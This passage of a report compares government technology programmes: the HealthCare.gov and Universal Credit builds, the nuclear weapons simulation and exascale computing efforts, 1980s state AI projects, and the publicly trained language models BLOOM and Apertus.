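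Parts of the system arrived too late for anyone to test it from end to end. On 26 September, a limited test showed that the site could handle far fewer users than planned, and CMS asked its hosting company to double the computing capacity within 72 hours. Even then, CMS's leaders held no formal discussion of a delay. The law required insurance cover to start by 1 January 2014, and HHS had chosen the opening date of 1 October, but some staff believed the law required that date. Others feared that a delay would help the law's opponents in Congress to repeal it.

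On 1 October 2013, 250,000 people were on HealthCare.gov at once, five times the number expected. The site began to fail within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The traffic was only part of the cause. Every visitor had to go through an account system that QSSI had not designed for that load, because it thought people could browse without an account. The marketplace software behind it was also very inefficient. In some cases it queried the database more than 100 times for an operation that needed one or two requests.

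### The repair

Three weeks after the launch, HHS appointed an experienced federal manager to lead the repair, and the government's chief technology officer recruited engineers from leading technology firms. These engineers worked alongside existing CMS staff and contractors, and managers assigned tasks by skill, regardless of employer.

The team first had to find out how the site was performing, because each contractor had been monitoring only its own part. One engineer recalled that they often learned from CNN that the site was down. CMS bought tools that displayed traffic, speed and errors together, and moved the work to a single operations centre in Maryland. Policy staff worked there too, so programmers who found an odd result could ask them what the rules required.

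CMS also made QSSI the systems integrator. The board that approved changes had often cancelled its meetings before the launch, but now it met daily and prioritised the fixes that would help most. Engineers had to fix account creation early because the bottleneck there kept them from seeing faults deeper in the system.

The team decided to fix the existing code because a full rewrite would have taken too long. CMS hired separate groups to start replacing three parts, including the account system, in case the repairs failed. It also added computing capacity and a waiting page that held back visitors when the site was full.

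In early November the site was working 42 per cent of the time. By the end of the month it was working over 90 per cent of the time and could handle more than 35,000 simultaneous users. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan by 28 December, and 5.4 million had by the end of the first enrolment period in spring 2014.

The parts the public did not see took longer. In February 2014 the system could not resolve about 2.6 million of 2.9 million cases in which an applicant's details did not match government records. CMS had to calculate payments to insurers manually. For the second year of enrolment, it cut about half of the features its managers wanted and stopped nearly all code changes more than five weeks before enrolment opened.

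### What HealthCare.gov cost

GAO traced how the largest contracts grew.

| Contract | Early amount | Later amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace system (CGI Federal) | $56 million, September 2011 | Over $209 million, February 2014 |
| Data hub (QSSI) | $30 million, September 2011 | Nearly $85 million, February 2014 |
| Continuing the marketplace system (Accenture) | $91 million, January 2014 | Over $175 million, June 2014 |

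The recovery fixed the website but did not control its cost. Accenture replaced CGI after the repair, and the cost of its contract nearly doubled within six months, partly because CMS again added requirements. CMS refused to pay about $267,000 of CGI's fee, roughly 2 per cent, but the cost-plus contract required it to pay for the hours CGI spent correcting defects.

GAO attributed the rising costs and delays mainly to changing requirements, which weak oversight made worse. The HHS Office of Inspector General considered the lack of a clear leader the most critical failing. The two explanations are compatible, because a leader with enough authority could have stopped the changes at some point, as several CMS staff wished someone had. But no manager at CMS could have made the Supreme Court or the states decide sooner. Some officials who joined after the launch blamed the difficulty of the job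 as much as its management.

### Universal Credit's first build

Universal Credit merges six payments to people who are out of work or on low incomes: Housing Benefit, Income Support, two tax credits, and the means-tested forms of Jobseeker's Allowance and Employment and Support Allowance. Under the old rules, some people who took on more work kept only 5p of each extra pound. The new payment would fall more gradually as earnings rose, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) would adjust it every month using pay data from the tax authority.

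In 2010 the government described the software as a development "of moderate scale" and promised to take the first claims in October 2013 and transfer everyone by October 2017. The DWP could not explain to the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits British government spending, how it had chosen the starting date. *From disaster to completion* (Timmins, 2026), a history for the Institute for Government think tank, quotes a ministerial adviser who says the scheme had to be running before the next election so that a new government could not easily cancel it. The minister responsible, Iain Duncan Smith, insists that civil servants gave him the timetable.

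The DWP had used requirements-first development, sometimes very successfully, but the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, now wanted iterative development, which the DWP had never tried. The DWP hired three of its usual large suppliers. At one point 1,000 people were working on the software in Warrington, Newcastle and London, while programmers in India wrote much of the code. Policy staff in London were still deciding how to align the rules of six benefits, and the detailed regulations were not complete until March 2013, more than two years after the work began.

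Security was another weakness. Claimants were to use the department's systems directly over the web for the first time. In January 2013 a review team visited the main development site and found staff in tears. One supplier's employee begged the reviewers not to let the system go online.

In February 2013 ministers and senior officials stopped funding development and in effect started again, a decision known as the reset. The public learned of it in September, when the NAO reported that the DWP had written off £34 million of software. The auditors blamed the lack of a detailed view of how Universal Credit was meant to work, and a "good news" culture that discouraged people from raising problems. By late 2014 the DWP had written off about £130 million of software or reduced its recorded value because it would be used for less time than planned.

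### A second system alongside the first

The Government Digital Service (GDS), a Cabinet Office unit of technologists, sent a small team to start a new version from scratch. In November 2013 ministers argued over what to do with the old one. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, wanted to scrap it. The DWP won the argument for using it on simple cases while the new version was developed, so that it could learn how claimants and jobcentres responded. Because of the security problems, staff had to do much of the work by hand, over the telephone or in person. In February 2014 fewer than 5,000 people were receiving Universal Credit, compared with almost a million in the original plan.

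The new digital service opened in November 2014 in a small part of Sutton, in south London. It had 24 claimants, all with very simple cases, and more than 100 people watching them and the software. It took until February 2016 for every jobcentre in Sutton to accept all types of new claim. The DWP then extended the service across the country, at first five jobcentres at a time, whereas CMS had opened HealthCare.gov to 36 states in one morning.

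The programme's leadership also became more stable. The programme had five heads in its first four years. Neil Couling, a long-serving DWP official who had run its jobcentres, took over in September 2014 and stayed for a decade, under ten secretaries of state. The DWP also appointed an independent chair for the programme board, because until then the person in charge had been leading the reviews of his own plans.

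The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did not begin in earnest to transfer people already on the old benefits until 2022. It closed the two tax credits in April 2025. Markson (2026) reports in *Universal Credit migration deadline extended as transition nears end* that the DWP closed Income Support and income-related Jobseeker's Allowance on 31 March 2026 but gave vulnerable people on the last two benefits more time. The DWP's *Completing the move to Universal Credit* shows that the department had by then sent notices to about 2.35 million people in 1.82 million households. The minister, Timms (2026), told Parliament in May that the move was due to finish by the end of June, except for a small number of people who still needed someone to manage their claim. Timmins puts the overall delay at nearly nine years.

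### What the engineers changed

Contractors did much of the work of repairing HealthCare.gov, although it is often remembered as a rescue by outside engineers. CGI's programmers stayed on to correct their own code, and QSSI coordinated the effort. The outside engineers were valuable because they could diagnose faults across company boundaries and had the authority to act on what they found. The repair is evidence that a government needs engineers who can judge a system and direct its repair, but it is little evidence of whether CMS could have built the site with its own staff.

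Universal Credit is stronger evidence for building in-house, because a government team began the version that eventually replaced the contractors' work. But the new service took far longer than first estimated, and in December 2015 only 140,000 people were receiving the benefit, compared with the 4 million originally planned. The switch to a government team was also not the only change, since the second attempt had a looser timetable and, before long, a settled leader.

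The failed first builds of HealthCare.gov and Universal Credit were both iterative in name, like Raytheon's GPS control system, but their programmers worked without real users and from rules that officials had not settled. In the Sutton trial, by contrast, the DWP paid actual claimants through the new service and expanded it only once it appeared to work.

The DWP could go slowly because the old benefits still worked. People who could not yet claim Universal Credit claimed those instead, much as GPS users could rely on the older control system while its replacement was late. Americans had no earlier federal marketplace to fall back on, although they could apply by telephone or on paper. CMS could still have admitted the public in stages during the six-month enrolment period, or started a few weeks late and kept the January date for insurance cover.

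### What political attention changed

Before HealthCare.gov opened, political attention made the work harder. White House staff took part in so many policy decisions that one CMS official said people at that level "had a lot of bosses", and the public promise of an October launch made delay seem impossible. After the failure, the same attention brought in people and money and made the repair the agency's most important task. It probably helped this time because everyone now shared the goal of a working site and could see every day whether they had one.

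Attention to Universal Credit had less obvious benefits. The original timetable resulted from pressure to get the programme irreversibly under way before the election. Stephen Brien, the adviser who described that timetable as political, said the programme's worst technical and political periods never coincided, and that the government might have stopped it if they had. The 2013 reset took place largely in private. That probably helped keep the two periods from coinciding, but it also made it easier for Duncan Smith to tell MPs that the scheme was on time and on budget when it was neither.

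After 2015, the government cut the value of Universal Credit by £4 billion, so the new system would eventually cost less than the benefits it replaced. This gave the Treasury, which had long doubted the scheme, a reason to support it, and helped the programme survive at claimants' expense.

### Software failure and policy failure

In the first weeks of HealthCare.gov, the software was clearly the problem. People wanted to buy the insurance, insurers wanted to sell it, and enrolments rose once the site worked. Neither the crash nor the recovery is evidence of whether the Affordable Care Act was a good law.

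Policy problems and software problems are easier to confuse in Universal Credit than in HealthCare.gov. New claimants originally had to wait six weeks for their first payment. The government had chosen to assess a month's earnings before paying anything, the DWP needed about a week to process the result, and the chancellor had added another week purely to save money. Ministers removed that extra week in 2018, which cut the wait to five weeks. Better software could have shortened the processing, but not the month-long assessment. Paying in arrears also left some tenants behind with their rent, which even perfect software would not have prevented.

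Other delays were administrative failures. In 2017 the DWP admitted it was paying only 80 per cent of claims in full and on time, and blamed many of the late payments on claimants not supplying the right information. The charity Citizens Advice reported that waits of 10 or 12 weeks were not unusual.

Policy changes also delayed the software. In 2016 the DWP postponed completion to March 2022, the first delay not caused by a fault in the programme. Ministers had limited support to two children per family and removed housing payments from most people aged 18 to 21, and both decisions required large rewrites. Measuring progress only against the original completion date would not distinguish this delay from the earlier ones.

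Universal Credit's costs remained high even after the system worked. In 2018 the National Audit Office (NAO) doubted that the programme would ever give value for money but thought it was too late to turn back, as ITPro's *NAO* reported. According to Civil Service World's *Universal Credit claims could cost DWP as much as the benefits it*, the DWP later cut the cost of handling a claim from £699 to £301, still more than twice the £128 implied by its business case. The NAO's *One in five legacy benefit claimants not switching to Universal Credit*, published in 2024, found that the programme would cost £900 million more than the DWP had planned in 2018 and take at least six years longer.

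The same audit found that 21 per cent of people told to move to Universal Credit had not claimed it and had lost their old benefits. Almost all of them had been receiving tax credits. Some may no longer have qualified or wanted to claim, so the figure does not measure technical failures. However, Universal Credit has still failed eligible people who do not claim it, even if the website works.

### The digital units

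Britain had set up GDS in 2011, before Universal Credit ran into trouble. The White House created the US Digital Service in August 2014 and chose Mikey Dickerson, a former Google engineer who had worked on the HealthCare.gov repair, to run it. The service sent small teams to agencies with urgent problems. Its Pentagon branch, the Defense Digital Service, helped Raytheon speed up its testing. 18F had opened a few months earlier inside the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much of the government's buying and property. It worked more like a consultancy, which other agencies paid to build software or help them buy it.

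President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service by executive order on 20 January 2025, and made it the home of his Department of Government Efficiency. The order redirected the unit towards modernising federal technology as part of a wider effort to cut costs. Some of its engineers soon resigned in protest. A temporary organisation inside it was due to end on 4 July 2026, but the order set no end date for the renamed service. The General Services Administration closed 18F on 1 March 2025, after judging it non-critical.

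GDS has lasted longer. In January 2025 the British government merged it with several other central technology teams, including one that builds AI tools for the civil service. The enlarged organisation kept the name GDS and is now part of the science and technology department.

The American units had shown that the government could recruit good engineers, but one administration could close or redirect the units within weeks. An agency that relied on them for technical judgement then had to find it elsewhere while still maintaining its systems and supervising its contractors.

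## Nuclear weapons simulation and exascale computing: software written by government laboratories

Laboratories owned by the US Department of Energy have written complex software since the 1950s, so the department has not had to borrow programmers from a central digital unit. Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, and Livermore, founded in 1952 to compete with it, both simulate nuclear weapons. Contractors operate both laboratories, so the programmers are not civil servants. The University of California employed them when they wrote the weapons codes described here.

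The laboratories' work resembles AI development more closely than a benefits system does. A large simulation, like a training run, divides one calculation among thousands of processors that constantly exchange data, and it can run for weeks. Both also need specialists who understand the machine as well as the problem. The main difference is that a physicist simulating an explosion starts from known equations.

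### Replacing nuclear tests

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the last in September 1992, according to Sandia Lab News (2024). While testing continued, the laboratories could use fairly crude simulations, because a test would show whether a design worked. Their programs modelled weapons in one or two dimensions and left out much of the physics.

After the tests stopped, the laboratory directors still had to tell the president every year whether the weapons were safe and reliable. Many of the weapons would soon be older than their designers had intended, and scientists did not know exactly how decades of radioactivity would affect the components. They wanted to simulate whole weapons in three dimensions. In 1996 the director of Los Alamos told Congress that such calculations would take 100 years on existing computers.

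The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) began in the mid-1990s with about ten years to develop simulations that could replace nuclear tests. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009) attributes the deadline partly to the age of the staff. Only people who had worked on real tests could properly judge whether a simulation agreed with the old data, and most of them would soon retire.

### Machines and codes in one programme

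Livermore estimated that it needed a computer that could do 100 trillion calculations a second, more than 7,000 times the speed of its best machine. No company sold one. ASCI therefore paid for the computers, the weapons codes and the supporting software, such as tools for finding errors and displaying results. It funded this work at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which does much of the weapons engineering.

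One committee, with members from the department and all three laboratories, planned the work and the budget. It could match each simulation to the machine that would be ready to run it. The Air Force had no such arrangement for the GPS satellites and their control software.

Companies built the computers, and laboratory engineers worked with them on the designs. Intel and Sandia produced the first machine to reach a trillion calculations a second. The laboratories could not count on the market to develop such machines without them. Nine manufacturers presented plans at a meeting in September 1994, and within six months nearly all of them had closed, were in financial trouble or earned most of their money from other products.

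ASCI spent two dollars on software for every dollar on hardware, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A New Day Dawns in Supercomputing* (2000). Larzelere puts total spending at $5.2 billion over the first decade, with more than 80 per cent going to people doing research.

The new machines linked thousands of ordinary processors, and most attempts to move the old codes directly onto them gave poor results. The laboratories rewrote some codes entirely. They generally used a standard library for communication between processors, so that they could move a program to the next machine without starting again.

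In November 1999 Livermore completed the first three-dimensional simulation of an exploding primary, the part of a nuclear weapon that triggers the rest. It took more than 20 days on 1,024 processors. By 2005 the laboratory had computers that ran well above the original target of 100 trillion calculations a second.

Larzelere concludes that ASCI achieved all its major goals, but he had helped to lead it at the start, and Livermore commissioned his history. Another insider's account of the software is much less flattering.

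### Six attempts at a weapons code

Douglass Post, a physicist who worked at both Livermore and Los Alamos, and his colleague Richard Kendall studied six ASCI code projects with almost identical goals. This is one of the few cases where several government teams attempted nearly the same program at the same time. *Lessons Learned from ASCI* (Post 2004) compares how long each project had been running when its first milestone was due with how long Post estimated it needed.

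| Project | Laboratory | Years under way | Estimated years needed | Met the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI A | Livermore | 3 | 8.7 | No |
| ASCI B | Livermore | 9 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Antero | Los Alamos | 4 | 6.6 | No |
| Shavano | Los Alamos | 3.5 | 8.1 | No |
| Blanca | Los Alamos | 8 | 7.4 | No |
| Crestone | Los Alamos | 8 | 6.7 | Yes |

Post based his estimates on a rule used for commercial software. The rule measures a program in function points, a weighted count of its inputs, outputs, files and connections, and raises that number to the power of 0.47 to give a schedule in months. ASCI A had 4,800 function points, which gives 54 months. Post multiplied this by 1.6 to allow for difficulties such as classified work and constantly changing computers. He allowed up to another year and a half for recruiting people and obtaining their security clearances, which brought the total to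 8.7 years.

The 1.6 is partly a matter of judgement, so these figures are not exact. But even the commercial rule alone gives four and a half years for a program of that size. ASCI A had three years, and Shavano, which was just as large, had three and a half.

Post blamed senior managers, who had asked for eight years' work in three and a half and changed the requirements six months before the deadline. When projects missed the deadline, the managers blamed the programmers and punished some of them. Post clearly sympathised with the programmers, but his table supports his claim about the schedule.

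Blanca is the exception, because it had enough time and 35 people, about twice as many as Post thought it needed. His summary covers only five projects and omits Blanca, which makes time look more decisive than it was. *Two Studies of ASCI (and no, that's not a typo)* (2007), a review by a programmer who had spent ten years helping scientists use parallel computers, says that the Blanca team was so fond of new programming techniques that it never delivered the science. Post also describes an unnamed project, presumably Blanca, as a failure that cost about $100 million. That project used more than half of Los Alamos's code development resources and included much computer science research.

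The managers eventually set more realistic dates. *Computational Science Demands a New Paradigm* (Post and Votta, 2005) reports that four of the six projects had reached their goals by 2004, two of them on the original schedule. The laboratories abandoned the other two, one of which was an attempt to join three existing codes that its developers had underestimated.

ASCI had planned from the start to drop two or three of the projects once it knew which were most promising, much as Groves had paid for several ways of enriching uranium. The failures were expensive, but the laboratories still had codes to use. An agency replacing a payments system usually buys only one system, so at the same failure rate it would have a one in three chance of getting nothing.

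### What the successful projects had in common

Post found that the successful teams built on earlier codes or prototypes, stayed close to the scientists who would use the program, and had capable people who worked well together. They used modern but proven programming methods, put most of their effort into better physics, and benefited more from good habits than from formal procedures.

Government engineers who know a subject well can still misjudge how long it will take to write software for it. Livermore and Los Alamos had simulated weapons for half a century, but they had used small teams that each wrote one part, and neither had run a large code project before ASCI.

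The basic requirements came from physics and stayed fixed, which made the job easier, as it had on Apollo and the Shuttle. Managers could still change what they wanted by a given date, and they did so just before the first milestone.

The teams could also check their results against physical evidence. They first had to verify that a code solved its equations correctly, and then validate it by showing that those equations described reality well enough. For validation they could use records of old nuclear tests and new experiments on parts of the problem. Physics Today's *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* describes plutonium experiments in Nevada that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

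Post and Votta consider a prediction made before an experiment much better evidence for a code than a match with old results, because programmers can adjust the code until it reproduces what they already know. The ASCI teams found thorough checking difficult even with special facilities, and they cannot directly check a simulation of a whole weapon without a full nuclear test. AI developers are worse off in one respect, because they have no accepted equations for how a model should answer a question.

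### The Exascale Computing Project

From 2016 to 2024 the Energy Department's Exascale Computing Project prepared software for the first American exascale computers, which can each perform a billion billion calculations a second. The project involved 15 laboratories and about 1,000 people, according to *DOE Exascale Computing Project Update for the September ASCAC Meeting* (Diachin, 2023). They worked on some two dozen applications, including models of wind farms, nuclear reactors and the climate, and on 76 shared software products.

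The project set minimum thresholds as its targets, and outside experts checked the results. Its director, Lori Diachin, presented the results to an advisory committee as the project was closing.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applications performing at least 50 times better than at the start | 6 of 11 | 9 |
| Science and energy applications solving a set problem at exascale | 5 of 10 | 7 |
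| Nuclear security applications solving a set problem at exascale | 2 of 4 | 3 |
| Points for making the software products work together | 34 of 68 | 55 |
| Development milestones completed by hardware companies | 214 of 267 | 267 |

The project passed every test, although most of the pass marks were set at only about half of its goals. The nine applications in the first row improved by factors of 70 to nearly 3,500. Better programming accounts for only part of this, because the applications also moved to newer computers. For example, a simulation of particle accelerators performed over 500 times better on the new Frontier machine than the 2016 version did on older hardware.

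Diachin (2024), in *DOE Exascale Computing Project*, says that the project finished "on time, under budget and far exceeding expectations". The total was $1.81 billion, and at the last count about $30 million of the planned spending had not been needed. But these results are measured against a budget and schedule that the department set in 2019, three years after work began. The project then made 366 formal changes to its plan, including two three-month extensions that cost $58 million and were needed because the new computers were late. Even so, few of the other software projects covered so far did as well.

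The department managed the project under rules written for construction. The teams had to learn these rules, and Diachin acknowledges that the burden was heavy at first. But they adapted them so that they could revise their plans as they learned, and they automatically tested their software on the machines that would run it. They also made collaboration a target and scored it.

### Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora

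The laboratories bought three exascale computers from private manufacturers. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, topped the standard ranking of the world's fastest computers in May 2022, but the exascale project's teams did not all get access to the full machine until April 2023. El Capitan, at Livermore, was for nuclear weapons work. Its builders were still installing processors in May 2024, so the project ran its successful science and energy tests on Frontier.

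Aurora, at Argonne in Illinois, had much more trouble. The laboratory announced it in April 2015 as a machine with less than a fifth of exascale performance, due for delivery at the end of 2018. TOP500's *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be America's First Exascale System* describes this machine as a counterbalance to two other new machines built around IBM and Nvidia chips. Intel then cancelled the processor planned for Aurora.

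Argonne and Intel redesigned Aurora as an exascale computer due in 2021. In July 2020 Intel announced problems manufacturing its new chips, which delayed the graphics processor that Aurora now depended on. The Department of Energy confirmed that Frontier would come first, according to Data Center Dynamics' *DOE confirms Aurora delayed, Frontier will be first exascale supercomputer*. Addison Snell, an industry analyst quoted in insideHPC's *Exascale Exasperation* (2020), accused Intel of unleashing "a plague of delays and decommitments" on its supercomputing customers.

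Workers finished installing Aurora's 10,624 processor units in June 2023, as The Next Platform reported. This was four and a half years after the original delivery date, although the machine was far more powerful than the one first ordered. Nearly a year later, Aurora ranked second in the world, but engineers were still fixing faults in its network and storage.

Aurora's software had to wait for its hardware, the reverse of what happened with GPS. Programmers had prepared on a smaller test system and written their codes to run on different manufacturers' chips. By May 2024, 13 application teams had everything they needed running on Aurora.

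The delay is poor evidence about how well governments build hardware, because it began in the factories of a leading chip company. The department could not have made the chips itself. It reduced the effect of the delay by ordering from more than one supplier, and its scientists could use Frontier in the meantime.

### Users, staff and competition from industry

The laboratories' software had far fewer users than a public website. By the end of 2023 the exascale project had only 361 users on Frontier. The laboratories could also tolerate a lot of manual work. Engineers at the computing centres wrote temporary fixes so that scientists could keep working until a fault was properly fixed.

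The codes are reliable partly because their users are experts. Post and Votta warn that an inexperienced person can easily get wrong answers from a good code, even on problems it is known to handle well. These successes are therefore weak evidence of whether the laboratories could run a service for millions of people. They are more relevant to training an AI model, which a small group of specialists can do before the public sees it.

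It may be harder to keep such specialists now than it was under ASCI. The exascale project taught more than 1,000 researchers to program graphics processors, which AI companies also use in very large numbers. According to Kothe (2025), a former director of the project, an advisory panel recommended in 2020 that the department retain the existing workforce and create careers for scientific programmers, among other things. But the department had no coordinated plan for what would follow the project, and Diachin reported in 2024 that it had lost key people as a result. Only about half of the application teams still had at least half of their former funding.

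Lockwood, who left one of the department's computing centres and later joined Microsoft, doubts that the government can catch up with industry. He argues that paying customers are more demanding than researchers. If Frontier is late, a scientist waits another six to twelve months for a result, while AI companies can earn large sums from a lead of a few months. He also says that unstable budgets drive staff away, and that the government considers a 50-megawatt computing centre large while industry does not. He sees a continuing role for the laboratories in traditional scientific computing, AI safety and AI for science, the last of which is the aim of the department's Genesis Mission.

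Lockwood has worked on both sides, though he chose industry and so might be expected to rate it more highly. His point about urgency depends on the goal. The Manhattan Project was in more of a hurry than most companies are, and ASCI had a deadline that its managers enforced too harshly. The problem of losing staff is harder to answer. Lockwood suggests that laboratories accept constant turnover and plan for it, as they do with researchers on short fellowships. That might work for adapting existing programs to a new machine. But the two weapons codes that met their first milestones had each been in development for at least eight years, and Post thought keeping a good team together was one of a manager's main jobs.

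## Government programmes to build AI, from the Fifth Generation to Apertus

Programmers at the weapons laboratories knew the equations they had to solve, but in the 1980s nobody knew how an intelligent machine would work. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative tried to build one in that decade, and both ended without doing so. By the 2020s companies had found a method that worked and published much of it. Public bodies have since used it to train competent language models, though not the best of their day.

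### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982. Japanese manufacturers had mostly followed IBM's designs, and the ministry wanted Japan to define the next kind of computer. Its planners hoped for machines that could translate between languages, understand speech and reason from stored knowledge.

The ministry set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo under Kazuhiro Fuchi, an engineer from a government laboratory. Fuchi borrowed most of his researchers from the big electronics companies for a few years at a time and insisted that they be young. ICOT began with about 40 researchers and grew to around 100. The companies also built the machines, but the ministry paid most of the cost, spending over ¥50 billion (about $400 million).

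Fuchi based the project on logic programming. In a logic program, the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of the steps the computer must take, and the computer searches for what follows from them. Given that Ann is Bob's parent, that Bob is Carl's parent and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Ann is Carl's grandparent. Fuchi's team believed that intelligence rested on inferences like this one. A computer could try many rules at once, so the team built machines with many processors working in parallel, designed specifically to run its own logic language.

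By 1992 ICOT had built much of the machine it had planned, but not a computer that could hold a conversation or translate reliably. It had several parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, and reported speeds of over 100 million inferences a second, within its original target range. It also had an operating system, experimental programs for legal reasoning and protein analysis, and a theorem prover that settled some open problems in algebra.

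Faster inference did little to help computers recognise a face or understand a sentence. People still had to supply the facts and rules, and nobody could write down the rules for those tasks.

The special hardware also lost its advantage. ICOT needed years to design a machine that only a few researchers would use, while makers of ordinary processors sold to a huge market and could afford to release faster designs every year or two. Programmers also got better at translating logic programs into instructions for ordinary chips, so standard workstations caught up. After the main project ended, ICOT spent its last two years or so adapting its software to run on standard machines, and released the software for free.

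### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Japan's plans alarmed US officials. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded ARPANET, began its own ten-year programme. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), puts the programme's cost at $1 billion.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to advance several technologies together. Better chipmaking would lead to new parallel computers, which would run better software for vision, speech and reasoning, and the military would build that software into its equipment. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, doubted that Congress would pay for such a general programme. He wanted applications that politicians and generals could picture, so the plan promised three, each with a date: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage a battle.

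The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle, a large eight-wheeled box full of computers. In 1985 it followed a road near Denver for about a kilometre at roughly walking pace. It later reached about 20 kilometres an hour on a clear road, but shadows and changes in the light caused errors in its vision software. The vehicle managed only short, slow trips across open country. DARPA ended the demonstrations in the late 1980s.

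The pilot's assistant relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. It was meant to warn of threats, suggest routes and diagnose faults. Contractors demonstrated versions of it in simulators, but it never entered service on a fighter.

The Navy's system did best. It helped staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii work out what would happen if a ship became unavailable and which ship could replace it. The developers tried early versions there, and the staff could keep using their existing methods if the software failed. The system was also the least ambitious of the three, because it worked from data on ships and schedules that people had already entered into a computer and did not have to interpret camera images.

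Kahn's plan depended on each technology being ready for the next, but the new parallel computers were hard to program, and contractors with a demonstration due often used commercial machines instead. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, thought AI researchers had promised too much and cut their funding sharply. DARPA shifted towards fast computers for science, where parallel machines found customers, and by 1993 it had dropped the programme's name.

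### Bad management or immature science

Roland and Shiman's history contains plenty of evidence of bad management. The programme's leaders disagreed about whether technology or applications should come first, their successors changed direction, and contractors had to meet public deadlines with unfinished research.

But Japan's project had one director, one technical approach and ten years of fairly steady money, and it came no closer to an intelligent machine. Private companies failed too. Several American firms, such as Symbolics, sold specialised computers for AI work, but their market collapsed in the late 1980s when ordinary workstations matched their performance. The two government programmes, which were run differently, and the private companies all failed at about the same time, most likely because the science was not ready.

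The later history of the driverless vehicle supports this. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize for crossing a stretch of desert without a driver, and no entrant got further than about eight miles. The next year five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Their builders had GPS, laser scanners, far faster processors and better statistical methods, which no manager could have given Martin Marietta in 1985. AI in the 1980s was in much the same position as nuclear physics in 1932, as described by Levin and Maas.

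Management did affect what each government had left at the end. DARPA had spread its money widely, so it could drop the applications and keep the work on parallel computing. It had also paid for research at Carnegie Mellon University, where in 1989 a student trained a small neural network, a program that learns from examples, to steer a van. That approach eventually led to modern AI. ICOT had designed its language, operating system and processors around a single theory of intelligence, so it could not easily switch to another. Unlike Groves, Fuchi backed only one method, although he had at least as much reason to be unsure what would work.

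### BLOOM

By 2022 AI developers knew much better what to spend money on. They trained neural networks to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text, and found that larger networks trained on more text generally performed better. This method needed a great deal of compute, and some governments already owned supercomputers that could provide it.

*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes the first large attempt to train a language model on a public machine. The model had 176 billion parameters and was trained on 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Two French public bodies granted time on the Jean Zay supercomputer, where training took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors.

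The project was organised very differently from Los Alamos. Hugging Face, a private company, started it with French researchers in language processing and then opened it to anyone. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and Le Scao and colleagues say that hundreds of them contributed directly. Participants divided themselves into 30 working groups, each organised by its own chairs. The French state paid for the machine but did not direct the work, which Hugging Face largely led.

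BLOOM was about the same size as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. Its developers called its results competitive, but a broad comparison by Stanford University later in 2022 placed it well below the best commercial models. That comparison was mostly in English, which understates the abilities of a model trained on 46 languages. Google had also used about six times as much compute to train PaLM, which it announced that April, as was used for BLOOM.

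### Apertus

The Swiss model Apertus, released in September 2025, was more clearly a public product. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists three leads, a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors. The larger of the model's two versions has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages.

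The main training run used up to 4,096 GPUs and about 6 million hours of GPU time. If renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, the run would cost about $12 million, excluding salaries, experiments and failed attempts.

Training Apertus was the largest job the supercomputer had ever run, and at first it ran erratically. The file storage was too slow, a fault in an Nvidia driver disrupted the processors, and a bug in the operating system crashed whole machines. The centre's engineers moved the data to faster storage, turned off the faulty driver feature and fixed the operating system, partly with help from suppliers. Training then ran steadily. The Air Force and the FBI had struggled even to supervise this sort of work.

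The team tested the finished model against others whose parameters anyone can download, including Llama 3.3 from Meta, Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit.

| Test (per cent) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge in 15 languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
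| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, best of ten attempts | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

Apertus scored lower than the two company models on all of these tests, even the one about Switzerland, although both were at least nine months older. The team did not compare it with the leading closed models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which were even stronger.

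Llama is an especially useful comparison because both models have 70 billion parameters and Meta also reported training on about 15 trillion tokens. The main training runs therefore needed roughly the same amount of compute, so a shortage of processors for Apertus's main run cannot explain the gap.

Some of the gap came from the team's own decisions. The team left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, including text collected before they asked. It also devoted about 40 per cent of the training text to languages other than English. And it had not yet used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the rival models had been trained this way and that it improves performance in mathematics and programming.

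Meta also had advantages not reflected in the size of the final run, including more money for experiments and a much larger model of its own to learn from. Such advantages make it harder to explain why OLMo 2 was better than Apertus at mathematics and general knowledge in English, since OLMo 2 came from a non-profit, has fewer than half as many parameters and learned from less text. Apertus was slightly ahead in other languages and on cultural questions, which its developers had set out to improve. They had built a respectable model for their purpose, but had not got as much from their compute as the best teams did.

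### South Korea's competition

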